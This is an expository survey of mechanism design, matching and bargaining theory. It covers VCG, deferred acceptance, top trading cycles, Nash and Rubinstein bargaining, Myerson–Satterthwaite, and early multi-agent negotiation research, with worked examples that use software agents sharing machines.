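Two agents must decide whether to upgrade the software on a machine they share. Each agent's value for the upgrade can be any number from −10 to 10, and the upgrade is efficient if the two values sum to more than zero. Suppose the values are 8 and −4. Under VCG, the upgrade goes ahead and agent 1 pays 4, the loss it causes agent 2. This payment has to leave the group. If it went to agent 2 as compensation, agent 2 would do better to report −7.9, because the upgrade would still happen and the compensation would nearly double.

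Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the late 1970s that this waste is unavoidable when agents' values can vary freely: no strategy-proof mechanism is both always efficient and always budget-balanced. Every strategy-proof and efficient mechanism must give each agent a transfer equal to the others' reported value for the chosen outcome, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. With two agents, the transfers add up to the welfare W(v₁, v₂) plus one term that depends only on v₂ and another that depends only on v₁. If the transfers sum to zero, W must be the sum of a function of v₁ and a function of v₂. It would follow that

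W(5, 5) + W(−5, −5) = W(5, −5) + W(−5, 5).

But the left side is 10 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 0, so no such mechanism exists.

Vickrey had met the opposite problem in 1961, when he described a public agency that buys from sellers and sells to buyers at prices that make honest reporting optimal for both. The agency pays out more than it takes in, and he doubted that such a scheme could ever justify its cost to the public. The same kind of deficit is why, as a 1983 theorem shows, two parties with private values can't always trade efficiently without a subsidy.

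In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed how to balance the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee of honesty. In their mechanism, each agent receives the *expected* benefit that its report brings to the others, and the others fund that payment. Suppose each agent in the upgrade example believes that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. If an agent reports r, the upgrade happens when the other's value exceeds −r, and the other's expected benefit is (100 − r²)/40. Agent 1 reports 8 and receives 0.9 from agent 2. Agent 2 reports −4 and receives 2.1 from agent 1. Agent 1 therefore pays agent 2 a net 1.2, and no money leaves the group.

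An agent with value t that reports r expects to earn t(10 + r)/20 + (100 − r²)/40, less a payment to the other agent that doesn't depend on r. This is highest at r = t, so honesty is an equilibrium given the agents' beliefs, but it isn't a dominant strategy. If agent 1 learned that agent 2 would report −4, agent 1 could report 4.1, still get the upgrade, and pay 0.02 instead of 1.2. Agents that can read one another's logs would quickly undermine the mechanism.

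Individual rationality can also fail. An agent whose value is −10 prevents the upgrade by reporting honestly, receives nothing, and must fund a payment averaging 1.67. Its principal would prefer to keep it out of the mechanism if that also meant no upgrade.

### What payments can implement

VCG maximises welfare, but a designer may want something else, such as making the worst-off agent as well off as possible. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that payments allow little freedom here when values are unrestricted. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, at least three of them can be chosen, and each agent may attach any number to each outcome. Then every social choice function that a strategy-proof mechanism can implement selects the outcome x that maximises

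w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x) + c(x),

where the weights wᵢ are fixed in advance, none is negative and at least one is positive. The designer may count agent 1's values double, or add a bonus c(x) for leaving the schedule unchanged. It can't protect the worst-off agent, because that would require the weights to shift with the agents' reports. Without payments, the corresponding result for voting leaves only dictatorship, which is the special case in which one agent has all the weight.

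Far more is possible when each agent's type is a single number, such as its value for one item. The key requirement, in Myerson's analysis, is that an agent's chance of winning must never fall as its value rises. Let Q(t) be the chance that an honest agent with value t wins, and U(t) its expected payoff. If that agent pretends to have a lower value s, it wins with chance Q(s), pays what an agent with value s would pay, and enjoys an extra t − s whenever it wins. Honesty therefore requires U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)Q(s). An agent with value s must likewise not gain by reporting t, so U(s) ≥ U(t) − (t − s)Q(t). Together these give

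(t − s)Q(s) ≤ U(t) − U(s) ≤ (t − s)Q(t),

and hence Q(s) ≤ Q(t).

No system of payments can make agents report honestly if the operator gives the hour to the second-highest bidder, as it might to spread capacity around. With values of 10, 7 and 4, B would win, but it would lose the hour if its value rose to 12.

If the rule does meet the condition, the same inequalities determine the payments, up to a constant. Write q(s) for an agent's chance of winning with a bid of s when the others' bids stay fixed. If values start at 0 and an agent with value 0 pays nothing, an agent that bids t pays

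t·q(t) − ∫₀ᵗ q(s) ds.

When a bid either wins for certain or loses for certain, this payment is the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose the operator wants to favour B and multiplies its bids by 1.5. B's bid of 7 counts as 10.5 and beats A's 10. B pays 10/1.5, or about 6.67, since any bid above that would have won. Under this payment rule, honesty is a dominant strategy if raising a bid never lowers an agent's chance of winning, whatever the others bid. If this condition holds only on average over the others' values, honesty is still an equilibrium given the agents' beliefs.

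The chances of winning determine each agent's payoff up to a constant, so two auctions that allocate the item in the same way and leave the lowest type equally well off raise the same revenue on average. This explains why Vickrey found equal average prices under his two rules. A seller that wants more revenue must change who wins. If three bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the seller has no use for the item, a second-price auction with a minimum price of 50 raises the most revenue on average. One time in eight, all three values are below 50 and the item goes unsold.

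### Deferred acceptance

Payments are sometimes impossible, illegal or unwelcome, as when schools admit pupils. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, Gale and Shapley (1962) studied how to pair members of two groups who have preferences about each other. A matching is *stable* if nobody would rather be alone than with their assigned partner, and no two participants would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Such a pair could ignore the matching and deal directly with each other.

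An example in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012) has four medical students and four hospital departments with one internship each: surgery (S), oncology (O), dermatology (D) and pediatrics (P).

| Student | Ranks departments | Department | Ranks students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, O, D, P | S | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | S, D, O, P | O | 4, 1, 3, 2 |
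| 3 | S, O, P, D | D | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 4 | D, P, O, S | P | 2, 1, 4, 3 |

In Gale and Shapley's *deferred acceptance* procedure, one side makes offers and the other side holds its best offer so far without committing to it. Suppose the departments make the offers. Dermatology approaches student 1, pediatrics approaches student 2, and surgery and oncology approach student 4. Student 4 holds oncology's offer and rejects surgery, which then approaches student 3. Every student now holds an offer and the procedure stops, with student 1 in dermatology, 2 in pediatrics, 3 in surgery and 4 in oncology.

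The matching is stable even though student 2 ends up with her last choice. Each of the other three departments has an intern it ranks above her, since otherwise it would have approached her first. The same reasoning applies to any preferences, so a stable matching between two groups always exists.

The result is different when the students make the offers. Students 1, 2 and 3 all apply to surgery, which keeps student 3. Student 1 then applies to oncology and student 2 to dermatology, where she displaces student 4, who goes to pediatrics. Three students do better than before and student 3 does equally well, while oncology, dermatology and pediatrics all do worse. Gale and Shapley proved that the side making the offers always gets its best stable matching, in which each of its members does at least as well as in any other stable matching, so whoever designs the procedure favours one side by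 letting it propose.

The procedure needs two separate groups. If agents pair up within a single group, there may be no stable matching. Gale and Shapley's example has four participants. The first likes the second best, the second likes the third best, the third likes the first best, and all three rank the fourth last. Whoever is paired with the fourth is the first choice of one of the other two, so those two would both rather be paired with each other.

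According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the economist Alvin Roth found in 1984 that the clearinghouse for new doctors in the United States used a procedure essentially equivalent to deferred acceptance, and that it had improved a market with a history of failures.

### Honesty in matching

Roth (1982) proved in *The Economics of Matching* that no procedure that always produces a stable matching makes honesty a dominant strategy for everyone. For example, two agents each need a machine, two machine owners each want one agent, and anyone may refuse a partner. Agent 1 prefers machine X and agent 2 prefers machine Y, but X's owner prefers agent 2 and Y's owner prefers agent 1. One stable matching gives both agents their first choice, and the other gives both owners theirs. If the procedure selects the matching the agents prefer, X's owner can get agent 2 by declaring agent 1 unacceptable,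 because the only stable matching is then the one the owners prefer. If it selects the matching the owners prefer, agent 1 can get X in the same way, by declaring Y unacceptable.

Roth also showed that deferred acceptance can confine the temptation to misreport to one side. Honesty is a dominant strategy for participants on the side that makes the offers, provided each wants only one partner. Those on the receiving side never gain by misstating their first choice, though they may gain by misstating lower ones. *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) showed that no stable procedure makes honesty a dominant strategy for colleges that admit several students, even when the colleges make the offers. An operator whose machine runs many agents' jobs is in the colleges' position, so a designer who wants honest rankings should have the agents propose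 and find another way to check the operators.

Even the proposing side is not fully protected against collusion. Roth gives an example in which one proposer misreports its ranking, keeps the same partner, and improves the result for two others. The proposer gains nothing by lying but also loses nothing, so it might lie as a favour or for a small bribe.

### Top trading cycles

If the matching does not have to be stable, it is easy to give agents no reason to lie. Agents can choose in a fixed order, each taking its favourite of what remains, as in a sports draft. No agent gains by taking anything else, but an agent that already holds something good may lose it to one earlier in the order.

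Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf addressed that problem in 1974 with a model in which each agent starts with one item and may exchange it. The survey *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* attributes the algorithm they used, *top trading cycles*, to Gale. Every agent points to the owner of the item it likes best, possibly itself. Since there are finitely many agents, the pointers must form a cycle. The agents in the cycle trade and leave, and the rest point again.

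Suppose five agents each hold one time slot. Agent 1 wants agent 2's slot, agent 2 wants agent 3's, and agent 3 wants agent 1's. Agent 4 also wants agent 1's slot and agent 5 also wants agent 2's, and each has the other's slot as its second choice. In the first round, agents 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle and each gets its favourite slot, which no swap between two of them could have achieved. With those slots taken, agents 4 and 5 point to each other and swap.

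No agent can end up with a worse item than its own, because it can always point to itself. Honesty is also a dominant strategy. Agent 4, for example, can't stop the first three from trading, since their cycle doesn't include it. It also loses nothing by waiting, because any agent whose chain of pointers leads to agent 4 stays in the procedure until agent 4 leaves. Agent 4 can therefore safely point to its true favourite in every round.

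The outcome also gives no group a reason to trade privately instead. Roth and Postlewaite showed in *Weak vs. strong domination* (1977) that if no trader is indifferent between any two items, top trading cycles finds the only allocation in which no group can rearrange the items its members started with to make some of them better off and none worse off. If traders are indifferent between some items, there may be no such allocation. This matters for software agents that often regard two identical machines as equally good.

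## Bargaining and trade between two parties, 1950 to 1983

Auctions and matching procedures compute an outcome from many agents' reports. Two agents that deal only with each other may have to bargain instead. For a long time, economists thought that theory could not predict the outcome of bargaining. Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, held that it depended on psychological traits outside their model (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*).

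### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) described a negotiation by the pairs of payoffs that the two parties can reach by agreeing, together with the disagreement point. The parties may also agree on a lottery between two outcomes. Nash looked for a rule that picks one pair of payoffs in every such situation. His conditions, under the names that Kıbrıs (2008) uses in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, are:

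- *Pareto optimality*: the agreement is Pareto efficient.
- *Symmetry*: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same payoff.
- *Scale invariance*: measuring one party's payoff in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the agreement.
- *Contraction independence*: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

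Only one rule meets all four. Write d₁ and d₂ for the disagreement payoffs. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, the rule picks the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

The proof rescales the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). If a reachable pair added up to more than 2, a lottery between it and (1, 1), with enough weight on (1, 1), would have a product above 1, so no such pair exists. The proof then adds imaginary agreements, none with a total above 2, until the set is symmetric. In this larger set, Pareto optimality and symmetry leave only (1, 1). By contraction independence, removing the imaginary agreements does not change the choice.

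Suppose two agents divide 100 units, and if they fail to agree, agent 1 gets 20 and agent 2 gets nothing. Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains over these fallbacks. If agent 1 receives x, the product is (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 60, so the agents get 60 and 40. Together they get 80 more units than they would without agreement, and each receives half of that on top of its fallback. In general, if the fallbacks are d₁ and d₂, agent 1 gets 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2. If agent 1's fallback rises from 20 to 40, its share rises to 70. If instead agent 2's fallback rises from 0 to 20, they split the units equally.

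By the same formula, agent 1 gains as much from lowering agent 2's fallback by 10 as from raising its own by 10, so it has a reason to threaten agent 2's fallback. Nash extended his theory to such threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). If a designer fixes the default outcome, the agents no longer have this reason to make threats.

The example assumes that each additional unit is worth the same to its recipient. If both fallbacks are zero but agent 2 is risk-averse and values y units at √y, the rule gives agent 2 only a third of the 100 units. Kıbrıs reports that, in general, a party's payoff rises as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. A principal with a more risk-averse agent therefore gets less, even when the deal itself involves no risk.

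Equal gains are also a special case. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter without money, and the rule has Bill give up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but these numbers can't be compared because each is on its owner's private scale. If the numbers were amounts of money and the two could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball, which he values more than Jack does, and pay Jack enough that each gained 9.

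Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. Suppose agent 1 in the 100-unit example can't use more than 60 units. Nash's rule still gives it 60, the most it can now get. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the condition with monotonicity: if new agreements become possible while the most each party could get stays the same, neither party may end up worse off. Their rule makes each party's gain proportional to the largest gain it could get. Without the limit, this rule also gives agent 1 60 units and agent 2 40. With the limit, agent 1 could gain at most 40 and agent 2 at most 80, so they get about 47 and 53.

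Nash's rule can violate monotonicity. Suppose each of two agents can get at most 100, which leaves the other with nothing, and the only compromise gives them 75 each. Nash's rule picks the compromise. If an agreement that gives 100 to agent 1 and 70 to agent 2 becomes possible, the rule switches to it, and agent 2 loses 5 because the pair has more options.

### Alternating offers

Nash's conditions leave out the process of negotiation. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simple negotiation in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide one unit. If the other agent accepts, the talks end. If it refuses, a round passes and it makes the next proposal. A unit received one round later is worth only δ₁ now to agent 1, and δ₂ to agent 2. These *discount factors* lie between 0 and 1, and a more patient agent has a higher one.

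*Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) shows that any division can be an equilibrium if each agent plans to refuse anything less than its share. But such plans rest on empty threats, because an agent that expects half in the next round should accept slightly less than half now. Rubinstein therefore required each agent's plan to be its best course from every point in the talks, including points the talks never reach.

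Let x be the share that agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that agent 2 keeps when it proposes. By refusing, agent 2 can get y one round later, which is worth δ₂y now, so agent 1 has to offer it that much and no more. The same holds with the roles exchanged:

x = 1 − δ₂y and y = 1 − δ₁x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, agent 1 keeps 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, and agent 2 accepts 0.29 immediately. How much each agent would lose by waiting determines the division, even though neither waits. This is the only equilibrium that meets Rubinstein's requirement, because applying the same reasoning to the highest and lowest shares that agent 1 could get in any such equilibrium shows that they are equal.

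### What the protocol changes

The designer of a negotiation protocol influences the division even without controlling the offers. If agent 2 goes first in this example, agent 1 gets 0.64 instead of 0.71. With equally patient agents, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), which is 0.53 when δ is 0.9 and 0.503 when δ is 0.99. Faster rounds bring δ closer to 1, which reduces the advantage of going first. If 0.9 and 0.8 are the discount factors for an hour and the time between offers shrinks towards zero, agent 1's share approaches 0.68 regardless of who goes first, so agent 1 still benefits from being more patient.

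Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved that the outcome of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. If one party is more patient, the limit is a version of Nash's solution that gives that party more weight. This supports using Nash's solution to predict what bargainers do, though a designer who wants a fair division may still prefer another rule.

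Deadlines can matter far more than who proposes first. If the protocol allows only one proposal, agent 1 can demand everything. If it allows two, agent 2 could demand everything in the last round, so agent 1 must offer 0.8 at the start and keeps 0.2. With three proposals agent 1 keeps 0.92, and with four it keeps 0.34. As the number of allowed proposals grows, these swings shrink and agent 1's share approaches 0.71.

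The outcome also depends on the form of the delay cost. If each agent pays a fixed fee per round instead of discounting, according to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, the first proposer takes the whole unit when its fee is lower than the other agent's. When its fee is higher, it gets only an amount equal to the other's fee. With fees of 0.01 and 0.02, swapping them changes the first proposer's share from 1 to 0.01. With equal fees there are many equilibria, some with real delay. The prediction also fails if the agents divide a dollar in whole cents and a round of delay costs each of them less than 1%, because any division can then be an equilibrium. Software agents that exchange offers in milliseconds could easily meet these conditions.

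The rules for ending talks determine whether a fallback improves an agent's share. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, they lose almost nothing by waiting, and agent 1 has an alternative worth 20. If each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse and leave the agents with 20 and 0, alternating offers lead to Nash's division of 60 and 40. If the talks never collapse but agent 1 is free to leave, the agents split the units equally, because agent 2 knows that agent 1 would not give up 50 to get 20. If the alternative were worth 70, agent 1 could credibly threaten to leave and would get 70. In *An outside option experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton found that this prediction performed well compared with the common practice of treating every alternative as a disagreement point.

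These precise results depend on having only two parties. Ray shows that three or more bargainers, if patient enough, can sustain many different divisions, including wasteful ones, even under Rubinstein's stricter requirement.

### Trade when values are private

Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences, and Rubinstein assumed that each knows the other's patience. Usually, though, a seller knows its own cost s of giving up an item and a buyer knows its own value v, but each can only estimate the other's. Trade is worthwhile whenever v is above s.

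Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller names a single price that the buyer can take or leave. A seller with a cost of 0.2 expects to earn (p − 0.2)(1 − p) from a price of p, which is largest at p = 0.6. Buyers with values between 0.2 and 0.6 then leave, although both sides would gain from trading at a lower price. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to the seller's use of the price to screen buyers. A buyer who names the price offers too little for the same reason. In either case, the two sides realise on average three quarters of the possible gains.

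In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no set of rules can eliminate the loss. They assumed that the buyer's and seller's values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, and that the intervals overlap. Under these conditions, no mechanism without outside money has an equilibrium in which trade happens exactly when it is worthwhile and neither party expects to lose by taking part. The revelation principle extends this result to every form of haggling. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, applies the result to purchases that a buyer's agent negotiates directly with a seller's agent.

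The proof depends on how much money it takes to keep both sides honest. One way is for the buyer to pay the seller's reported cost and the seller to receive the buyer's reported value, so that neither side's report affects its own price. If the buyer's value v is 0.8 and the seller's cost s is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and somebody else has to supply the other 0.5. Each side gains 0.5, which is the whole gain from the trade, so the mechanism pays out twice what the trade creates.

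In the uniform case, no efficient mechanism works with a smaller subsidy. As in an auction, each side's chance of trading determines its expected payoff up to a constant. The constant can't be negative, because a buyer with value 0 and a seller with cost 1 never trade and would then lose by taking part. The average gain from trade, counting cases without trade as zero, is 1/6, and the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is also 1/6.

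### The best that two parties can do

Without a subsidy, the mechanism must rule out some trades. A buyer can pretend to have a lower value, so allowing a trade at value v means leaving some profit to the fraction 1 − v of buyers with higher values. Likewise, allowing a trade at cost s means leaving some profit to the fraction s of sellers with lower costs. The trade creates a surplus of v − s but requires leaving (1 − v) + s in profit to these buyers and sellers. For the budget to balance, the difference, 2(v − s) − 1, must average at least zero over the trades that happen, so the average gap between value and cost must be at least 1/2.

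If every worthwhile trade goes ahead, the average gap is only 1/3. Refusing all trades with a gap below c raises the average to c + (1 − c)/3, which reaches 1/2 when c = 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this is the best possible mechanism: trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least a quarter. The average gain is then

∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64,

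or 27/32 of the possible 1/6. Seven sixteenths of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the least valuable ones and account for only 5/32 of the gains.

A simple game can reach this limit. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller who values the item at s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer who values it at v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. With s = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer offers about 0.48, and they miss a trade worth 0.2. The game also has worse equilibria. If the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always offers 0, neither can gain by changing its price alone, and essentially nothing sells.

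A designer who wants honesty to be a dominant strategy has even less choice. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, cite a 1987 result that, under some technical conditions, such a designer can only fix a price in advance, possibly by lottery. In the uniform case, a fixed price of 1/2 secures three quarters of the possible gains. Liu and colleagues also showed that when honesty only has to be an equilibrium, the best mechanism secures at least half of the possible gains under any distribution, and barely more than half under some.

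The theorem does not rule out efficient trade in every case. If the parties know that the buyer's value is above the seller's cost, any price in between is efficient. A fixed price can also be efficient if only a few values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, and a price of 2 lets the parties make every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, showed that efficient trade can be possible if the value a party puts on the item depends on how much money it has.

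### Ways round the theorem

An outside party could pay the subsidy. A company might do this for trades between its own departments, but in the uniform case it would spend as much as it gained. A broker who wants a profit would restrict trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that the most profitable broker allows trade only when the gap is at least 1/2, which halves the possible gains, and the broker keeps half of what remains. The operator of a marketplace for agents would have the same incentive to restrict trade if all trades had to pass through it.

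With many buyers and sellers, the loss can become small. McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, designed an auction in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides and at most one worthwhile trade, the least valuable, is lost. Suppose four buyers value an item at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and four sellers have costs of 2, 4, 5 and 9. Pairing the highest values with the lowest costs gives three worthwhile trades. The trial price is halfway between the fourth buyer's value and the fourth seller's cost, (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. The third buyer would not pay that, so the auction drops the third pair and uses that pair's reports as prices. The other two buyers pay 6 each, and their sellers receive 5. The traders and the auctioneer together gain 12 out of a possible 13. If the fourth seller's cost were 7, the trial price would be 5.5 and all three pairs would trade.

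In the version with two trades, the auctioneer keeps 2. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016) point out in *SBBA* that this surplus is sometimes almost the entire gain, leaving very little for the traders. They designed a variant in which the auctioneer keeps no money.

Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that even two parties can allocate an asset efficiently without a subsidy if each starts with half of it. A party that might either buy or sell has less reason to misstate the asset's value in one direction. An operator could therefore give two agents equal claims to a machine instead of assigning it to one and relying on resale.

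Finally, a trusted third party that knows both values can set the price. If an hour of computing time is worth 10 to the buyer and 7 to its owner, a price of 8.5 gives each a gain of 1.5, which is Nash's solution. The third party has to learn the values in a way the agents can't influence, for example from records of what their jobs earn. If it asks them, the buyer has a reason to answer 8 and the owner has a reason to answer 9, and if both do, the hour goes unsold.

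## Software agents become the participants, 1980 to 2010

Computer scientists used bids and contracts inside computer networks before they worried about incentives. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for a network of processors to share work without a central controller. A processor with a task broadcasts an announcement that describes the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. Idle processors rank the announcements they receive and bid on the one that suits them best. The announcing processor then awards the contract, and the winner may split the task and announce the parts in the same way.

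The bids in Smith's simulation of a vehicle-tracking system contain no prices. Each sensor station bids by telling the nearest processing station its position and its sensors, and the processing station picks a set of bidders that covers its area. If the stations had belonged to different companies and earned money from contracts, a station might have claimed a sensor that it did not have. Smith could ignore this possibility because one team programmed all the stations. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, count the Contract Net among systems whose designer can impose any useful behaviour on every agent.

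In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed adding prices to computing systems, a design they called *agoric*, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Machine owners would charge programs for storage and processor time, and the programs would pass these costs on to whoever used them, perhaps adding a royalty. Their companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), proposed scheduling processor time by auction. Miller and Drexler argued that fixed rules in an operating system could not cope with large and varied networks, because knowledge of each job's value is scattered among thousands of programmers.

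Miller and Drexler also saw an advantage over human markets, because a computer system can make it impossible for one program to read or alter another's contents, whereas a legal system can only punish theft. Keeping accounts adds overhead, though, and for a very small transaction the overhead outweighs the benefit of a better allocation. They therefore expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", much like firms in an economy. Their case for markets relied on competition to keep prices informative, and competition is little help when two programs have to deal with each other and each has information the other lacks.

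### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

In their 1993 lecture *Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meeting to agree on rules for how the scheduling assistants in their handheld computers would deal with one another. No company can program its rivals' agents, but together the companies can choose rules under which each does best by building an honest agent.

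Their main example has two postmen who start at the same post office with different letters. Letters weigh nothing, so only the distance walked matters, and the postmen can walk less by exchanging letters before they leave. If they can't agree, each delivers his original letters. Under the rules, they divide the letters to maximize the product of the distances they save, which is Nash's bargaining solution.

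Suppose the addresses lie on a circular road 8 miles long. Agent 1 has letters for a house 1 mile from the post office and for one 3 miles away in the opposite direction. Agent 2 has one letter, for the house halfway round. Working alone, each would have to walk 8 miles. If both are honest, they toss a coin, one of them walks the whole circle with all the letters, and each expects to walk 4 miles.

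Agent 1 can do better by hiding the letter for the nearby house. It then appears to need only a 6-mile trip, so it can't be expected to accept the full circle. Based on the declared letters, the only efficient division that leaves neither agent worse off is for agent 2 to deliver both of them. Agent 1 then walks only 2 miles to deliver the hidden letter. An agent can also gain by inventing a *phantom* letter. If both agents have to visit a near house and a far one, agent 1 can claim to have another letter for a house beyond the near one, which makes agent 1 the natural choice for that side of town.

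Both lies work because letters can be divided in only a few ways. Rosenschein and Zlotkin therefore let the agents agree on a lottery in which one of them delivers everything. Let p be the chance that agent 1 makes all the deliveries. With the letter hidden, agent 1 appears to save 6 − 8p miles and agent 2 saves 8p. The product of these savings is largest at p = 3/8. Agent 1 then walks 8 miles with probability 3/8 and 2 miles otherwise, for an average of 4.25 miles. It would have done better to be honest. Phantom letters also become risky, because agent 1 may have to hand over a letter that doesn't exist.

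A *decoy* letter is harder to prevent. The postman writes it on the spot if anyone asks to see it, and on some road networks this pays even under the lottery. Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that no such lie can pay if costs are *concave*, meaning that an extra set of tasks never adds more to a large workload than to a smaller one that the large one contains. Writing c for cost, with workload X contained in workload Y and extra tasks Z, the condition is

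c(X ∪ Z) − c(X) ≥ c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y).

Sending faxes meets this condition if the only cost is connecting to each destination, because adding a fax to a destination already on the list costs nothing. Postal rounds don't always meet it. A house in the middle of town may be on the way for a postman who serves the western half but a detour for one whose best route runs round the edge. The companies would therefore have to know what kind of task their agents will exchange before choosing a safe protocol.

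The agents also need a way to reach the deal with the largest product. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes the *monotonic concession protocol*, in which both agents make proposals at the same time. In every later round, each agent either repeats its proposal or makes one that is better for the other. They agree when one of them likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, and the talks fail if both refuse to concede in the same round. Rosenschein and Zlotkin named the protocol in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*, though *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) traces the basic ideas to the 1950s.

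The rules don't specify who should concede. Under the economist Frederik Zeuthen's strategy, each agent compares what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal with what it would lose if the talks failed. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units and get nothing without a deal. Agent 1 asks for 90, and agent 2 asks for 80. By conceding fully, agent 1 would lose 70 of its 90, or 78%, while agent 2 would lose 70 of its 80, or 88%. Agent 1 is therefore less willing to risk failure, so it lowers its demand to 79, just enough that agent 2 must concede next. The agent that concedes is always the one whose proposal gives the smaller product when the two agents' amounts are multiplied, so the talks end at the division with the largest product, here 50 units each.

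The strategy has a weakness at the end. If both agents are equally willing to risk failure, it requires both to concede, but either might do better by standing firm while the other concedes. If both stand firm, they get nothing. Endriss describes a simpler protocol without this problem, in which each agent submits one proposal and the proposal with the larger product wins. An agent then does best to propose its favorite among the deals with the largest product.

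### Agents that calculate

Critics had long complained that game theory assumes that people calculate perfectly. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, accepted the complaint but suggested that the assumption of "hyper-rationality" might suit software, which presumably computes far better than people do. The theory might therefore be most practical when applied to computerised agents.

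He also pointed out a danger that human traders rarely face. A purchasing agent needs its owner's maximum price, and a seller that learned this number could charge exactly that. Simple strategies can reveal such numbers. If a selling agent accepts any offer above its owner's minimum, a buyer can find that minimum by starting at zero and raising its offer a cent at a time until the agent accepts. Varian proposed using mechanisms like Vickrey's auction, in which revealing one's value does no harm, but he warned that sellers could still estimate a buyer's limit from records of past behaviour.

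### Scheduling work on other people's machines

Economists mostly wanted to maximise welfare, which the VCG mechanism can do, but computer scientists often have other goals. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Nisan and Ronen (2001) considered how to assign a set of tasks to n machines with different owners. Each owner privately knows how long their machine would need for each task, and their cost is the total time the machine spends working. The designer can pay the owners and wants to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last machine finishes.

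The VCG mechanism for this setting gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time and pays it the second-shortest time reported. This is a separate second-price auction for each task, so reporting true times is a dominant strategy. But the mechanism minimises total work rather than the makespan. Suppose there are three tasks and three machines, and each task takes 0.99 hours on machine 1 and 1 hour on either of the others. Machine 1 gets all three tasks and finishes after 2.97 hours, whereas giving each machine one task would take only 1 hour.

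With n machines, the VCG makespan is at most n times the best possible one. Even if VCG assigns every task to one machine, that machine needs no more than the sum of the tasks' shortest times. The best schedule involves at least that much work, so at least one of its n machines must be busy for at least 1/n of that sum.

Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no strategy-proof mechanism without lotteries can guarantee a better factor than n, but they proved only that none can guarantee a factor below 2. Their argument shows how strategy-proofness restricts the schedule. Suppose four tasks would each take either of two machines an hour, and the mechanism assigns two to each. Machine 1 then becomes almost instantaneous at its own two tasks and very slightly slower at the other two. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, the payment offered to machine 1 for any set of tasks can't depend on its own report.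 Its total time has fallen more for its present set than for any other, so it must still get exactly that set. Machine 2 therefore works for two hours, even though machine 1 could take over one of its tasks and cut the makespan to about one hour. With small changes, the argument gives the same factor for a different initial split.

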